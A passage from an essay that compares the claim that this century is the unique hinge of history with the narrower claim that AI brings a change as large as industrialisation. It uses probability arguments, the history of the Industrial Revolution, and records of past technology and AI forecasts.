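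MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output per atom in the galaxy would be 10 billion billion times today's total world output, so growth this fast must be temporary. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he put the chance that this century is the most influential at 0.1 to 1 per cent, and called the figures very unstable.

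### The dispute over where to start

The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to that post, rejected its starting probability. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent seizure of power, can happen only once, so they are more likely to come in an early century than in a late one that humanity may never reach in the same condition. Ord used a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is

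1/(n + 2)

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives the claim a 1 in 2,002 chance of being true. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, far more than in a typical century. If each life counts equally, instead of each year, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. A variant of the rule that Ord prefers gives 2.5 per cent. Reaching even odds would then take evidence only 19 or 39 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

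MacAskill answered that the same rule would give the first human a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew billions would follow. The result also depends on whether the count begins with the first humans or the first mammals. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, but would use it for events that rule out later ones. He thought MacAskill's method implied, before anyone had studied the risks, that there was almost no chance of extinction or permanent rule in the next century.

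Ord is right that nobody should dismiss those dangers by arithmetic alone. But his 5 per cent figure depends heavily on counting lives, since counting years instead makes it a hundred times smaller.

Mogensen points out a different problem, which concerns averages. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 centuries remain. The average is about 9,000 centuries, so it is tempting to put the chance that this one is the most influential of those left at 1 in 9,000. But if no others follow, this century is certain to be the most influential of those left. The correct calculation is

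0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10 per cent

MacAskill's claim was about a civilisation that survives for a very long time, and in that case the chance in this example is still 1 in 10,000. Mogensen objects that assuming survival removes the danger that led Parfit to speak of a hinge. The two are largely assessing different claims, and MacAskill's, which has the low starting probability, is narrower than what Parfit meant.

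### Another change as large as industrialisation

The comparison between AI and industrialisation requires only that this century contain a change of a size that has occurred before, not that it be the most important century of all. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley treats farming and industry as the only two transformations of this magnitude since people lived by hunting and gathering. Two in roughly 100 centuries gives any one century about a 2 per cent chance of containing such a change. Raising that chance to 50 per cent takes evidence that is 49 times more likely if the change is under way than if it is not. If this century is one of 10,000, a 50 per cent chance that it is the single most influential takes evidence that is 9,999 times more likely if it is than if it is not.

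The table shows how likely each claim becomes after evidence of a given strength.

| Ratio | Most influential of 10,000 centuries | Change like farming or industry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 49 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 67% |
| 9,999 | 50% | 99.5% |

In his 2019 post, MacAskill guessed that people in an ordinary century might have a 1 per cent chance of seeing strong signs that theirs was the hinge of history. Such signs would then be at most 100 times as likely in a hinge century as in an ordinary one. Evidence of that strength would leave the hinge claim at 1 per cent but make a change like industrialisation more likely than not. However, people may see false signs of a new industrial age much more often. If they see them in one ordinary century in ten, the signs are at most 10 times as likely when the change is real, and the chance of such a change is only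 17 per cent.

Both starting points are weak. Nobody knows whether civilisation will last another ten centuries or another million, and the figure of 10,000 largely determines the answer. The 2 per cent comes from a count that begins with farming, so it was bound to include at least one large change. Counting from the first humans instead gives 2 in 2,000, which raises the ratio needed from 49 to 999. Farming also took thousands of years to spread, so assigning it to one century is artificial. But the last two centuries have had far more inventors than the previous hundred centuries, which might make another large change likelier than the count implies.

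Even with the less favourable count, the comparison with industrialisation needs a tenth of the evidence needed to show that the present is the unique hinge of history. But the calculation covers only the size of a change, so a 50 per cent chance of another industrial revolution would not mean a 50 per cent chance that a few firms or governments end up controlling it.

### What MacAskill now thinks he got wrong

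By 2025 MacAskill was forecasting a century of technological progress in a decade. He had previously expected broad trends to continue because they had been stable for a century. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he changed his mind because he had lost confidence in the "outside view", which judges a case by how things usually go. The "inside view" reasons from the mechanism at work in the case itself. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, although the previous decades gave little hint of it.

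MacAskill said that people he knew who reasoned this way had since been right about the pandemic, when a vaccine would arrive, solar power and the growth of AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had improved. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, and there were good records of how fast compute and algorithms were improving. He expected unusually fast progress over the next five or ten years because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

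His new evidence supports the comparison with industrialisation better than it supports the claim that this century is a unique hinge. A trend in computing power can show that AI will soon be capable, but it is very weak evidence of how this century ranks against thousands of future ones. He also kept only an informal record of the two methods, which he regretted in the interview, and people remember their friends' successes more easily than their failures. He acknowledged that most superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, did not share his views.

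### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

According to Wrigley (2003), Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the Industrial Revolution, were unaware of the transformation and dismissed the possibility of it. They argued that production needs land as well as labour and capital, and that land is fixed. Making more cloth required more pasture for sheep, and making more iron required more trees for charcoal. A growing economy would have to use poorer soil or work good soil harder, so profits and wages would eventually fall and growth would stop. Malthus added that population tends to multiply while the food supply at best grows by steady additions (Wrigley 2003). Ricardo wrote in 1817 that this outcome would be "rendered permanent by the laws of nature".

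Britain was already escaping from that limit by burning coal. Coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, about 60 per cent in the 1750s and nearly 80 per cent in the 1800s, according to estimates in an article on the economics site VoxEU. When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal was therefore already the main source of energy.

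Earlier periods of growth had always faded, and the three economists had a convincing theory of why. Their mistake is therefore a warning about relying on theory as well as on past patterns, because a good account of how an economy works can fail when something replaces the scarce input. Jones's argument that weak links will slow AI has the same form. It could hold for as long as some tasks need people, then quite suddenly stop holding.

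Some people did notice part of the change. The Open University describes a fascination in the 1780s with the cotton mills, their new machines and their fast-growing exports. But nobody in the 1780s could yet have known that the growth would last, and Wrigley considers why it did not stop the most important question about the Industrial Revolution. He writes that an ordinary person in the 1790s would have known about the revolution in France and been astonished to hear that there was another one at home.

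The name "industrial revolution" also came later. According to *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, French writers in the 1820s began to contrast Britain's industrial revolution with their own political one, and Engels and Marx used the term when they wrote about the suffering of workers. Lectures by the historian Arnold Toynbee, published in 1884, made it popular in English. *Arnold Toynbee and the Industrial Revolution* describes them as the first attempt to treat Britain's move to a machine economy as history. Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* only seven years later. Even in hindsight, it was hard to judge how sudden the change had been. A historian called it "sudden and violent" in 1896, but the work of Crafts and Harley later cast doubt on that description.

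Political turning points may be easier to recognise, because they have dates and documents. John Adams, the second American president, predicted that the institutions his generation was creating "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". They may not last that long, but he knew that he was helping to found something lasting. People would probably notice at once if somebody used AI to carry out a coup, whereas a slow loss of workers' bargaining power could look like ordinary business for decades.

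### Revolutions that did not arrive

People have also announced changes that never came. "The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson from American academics, writers and activists, forecast almost unlimited output from computers and asked for a guaranteed income for all. American unemployment was lower five years later. The memorandum had a much stronger case for the other two revolutions in its title, which were in weapons and human rights. Intelligent people could recognise some of the large changes of their own decade and still be badly wrong about another.

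Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is a more recent example. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Predicting that the software would improve was easier than predicting what hospitals would do with it.

MacAskill's 2019 post lists cases where people exaggerated dangers, such as those of trains, bicycles, nuclear power and horse manure in cities. Most of these examples concern danger rather than importance, and trains were hugely important despite the foolish fears about them. He called his examples anecdotes and hoped someone would count how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. Without such a count, nobody can say with much confidence how much widespread belief in an AI revolution should raise our estimate of its likelihood.

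### Forecasts of AI and their results

Forecasts about AI are easier to check, because many of them include a number and a date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

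| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, as METR measures it | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
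| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

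Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores, which follow a curve where a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

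Forecasters have not always been too cautious. In a survey of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills, though it was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking. Todd may prove too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026. His errors are also less independent than they look in a table. If one general improvement in AI raises scores in both mathematics and programming, a forecaster who fails to foresee it will be wrong about both.

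The scores are still a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop improving. They also make superforecasters' disagreement with MacAskill less persuasive, at least on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. But they do not show that people are underestimating AI's effects on society by the same amount. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. The shortage of white-collar jobs may be an early sign of such an effect, but its cause is uncertain.

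Forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly the technology would improve but were roughly right about the economy. That record is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. It is also consistent with a coming intelligence explosion, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect only once AI does nearly all research. If capabilities keep arriving years earlier than forecast, AI may reach that point sooner than most people expect, even though the economy looks normal today.

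Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study expect AI to be the "technology of the century" by 2040, with effects like those of electricity, according to Gizmodo. The institute's earlier panel had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and AI reached that standard in 2025. That error is a reason to think a larger change is more likely than the experts do, but only a modest one, because an olympiad has fixed questions and a marking scheme, which a forecast about who will control AI in 2040 lacks.
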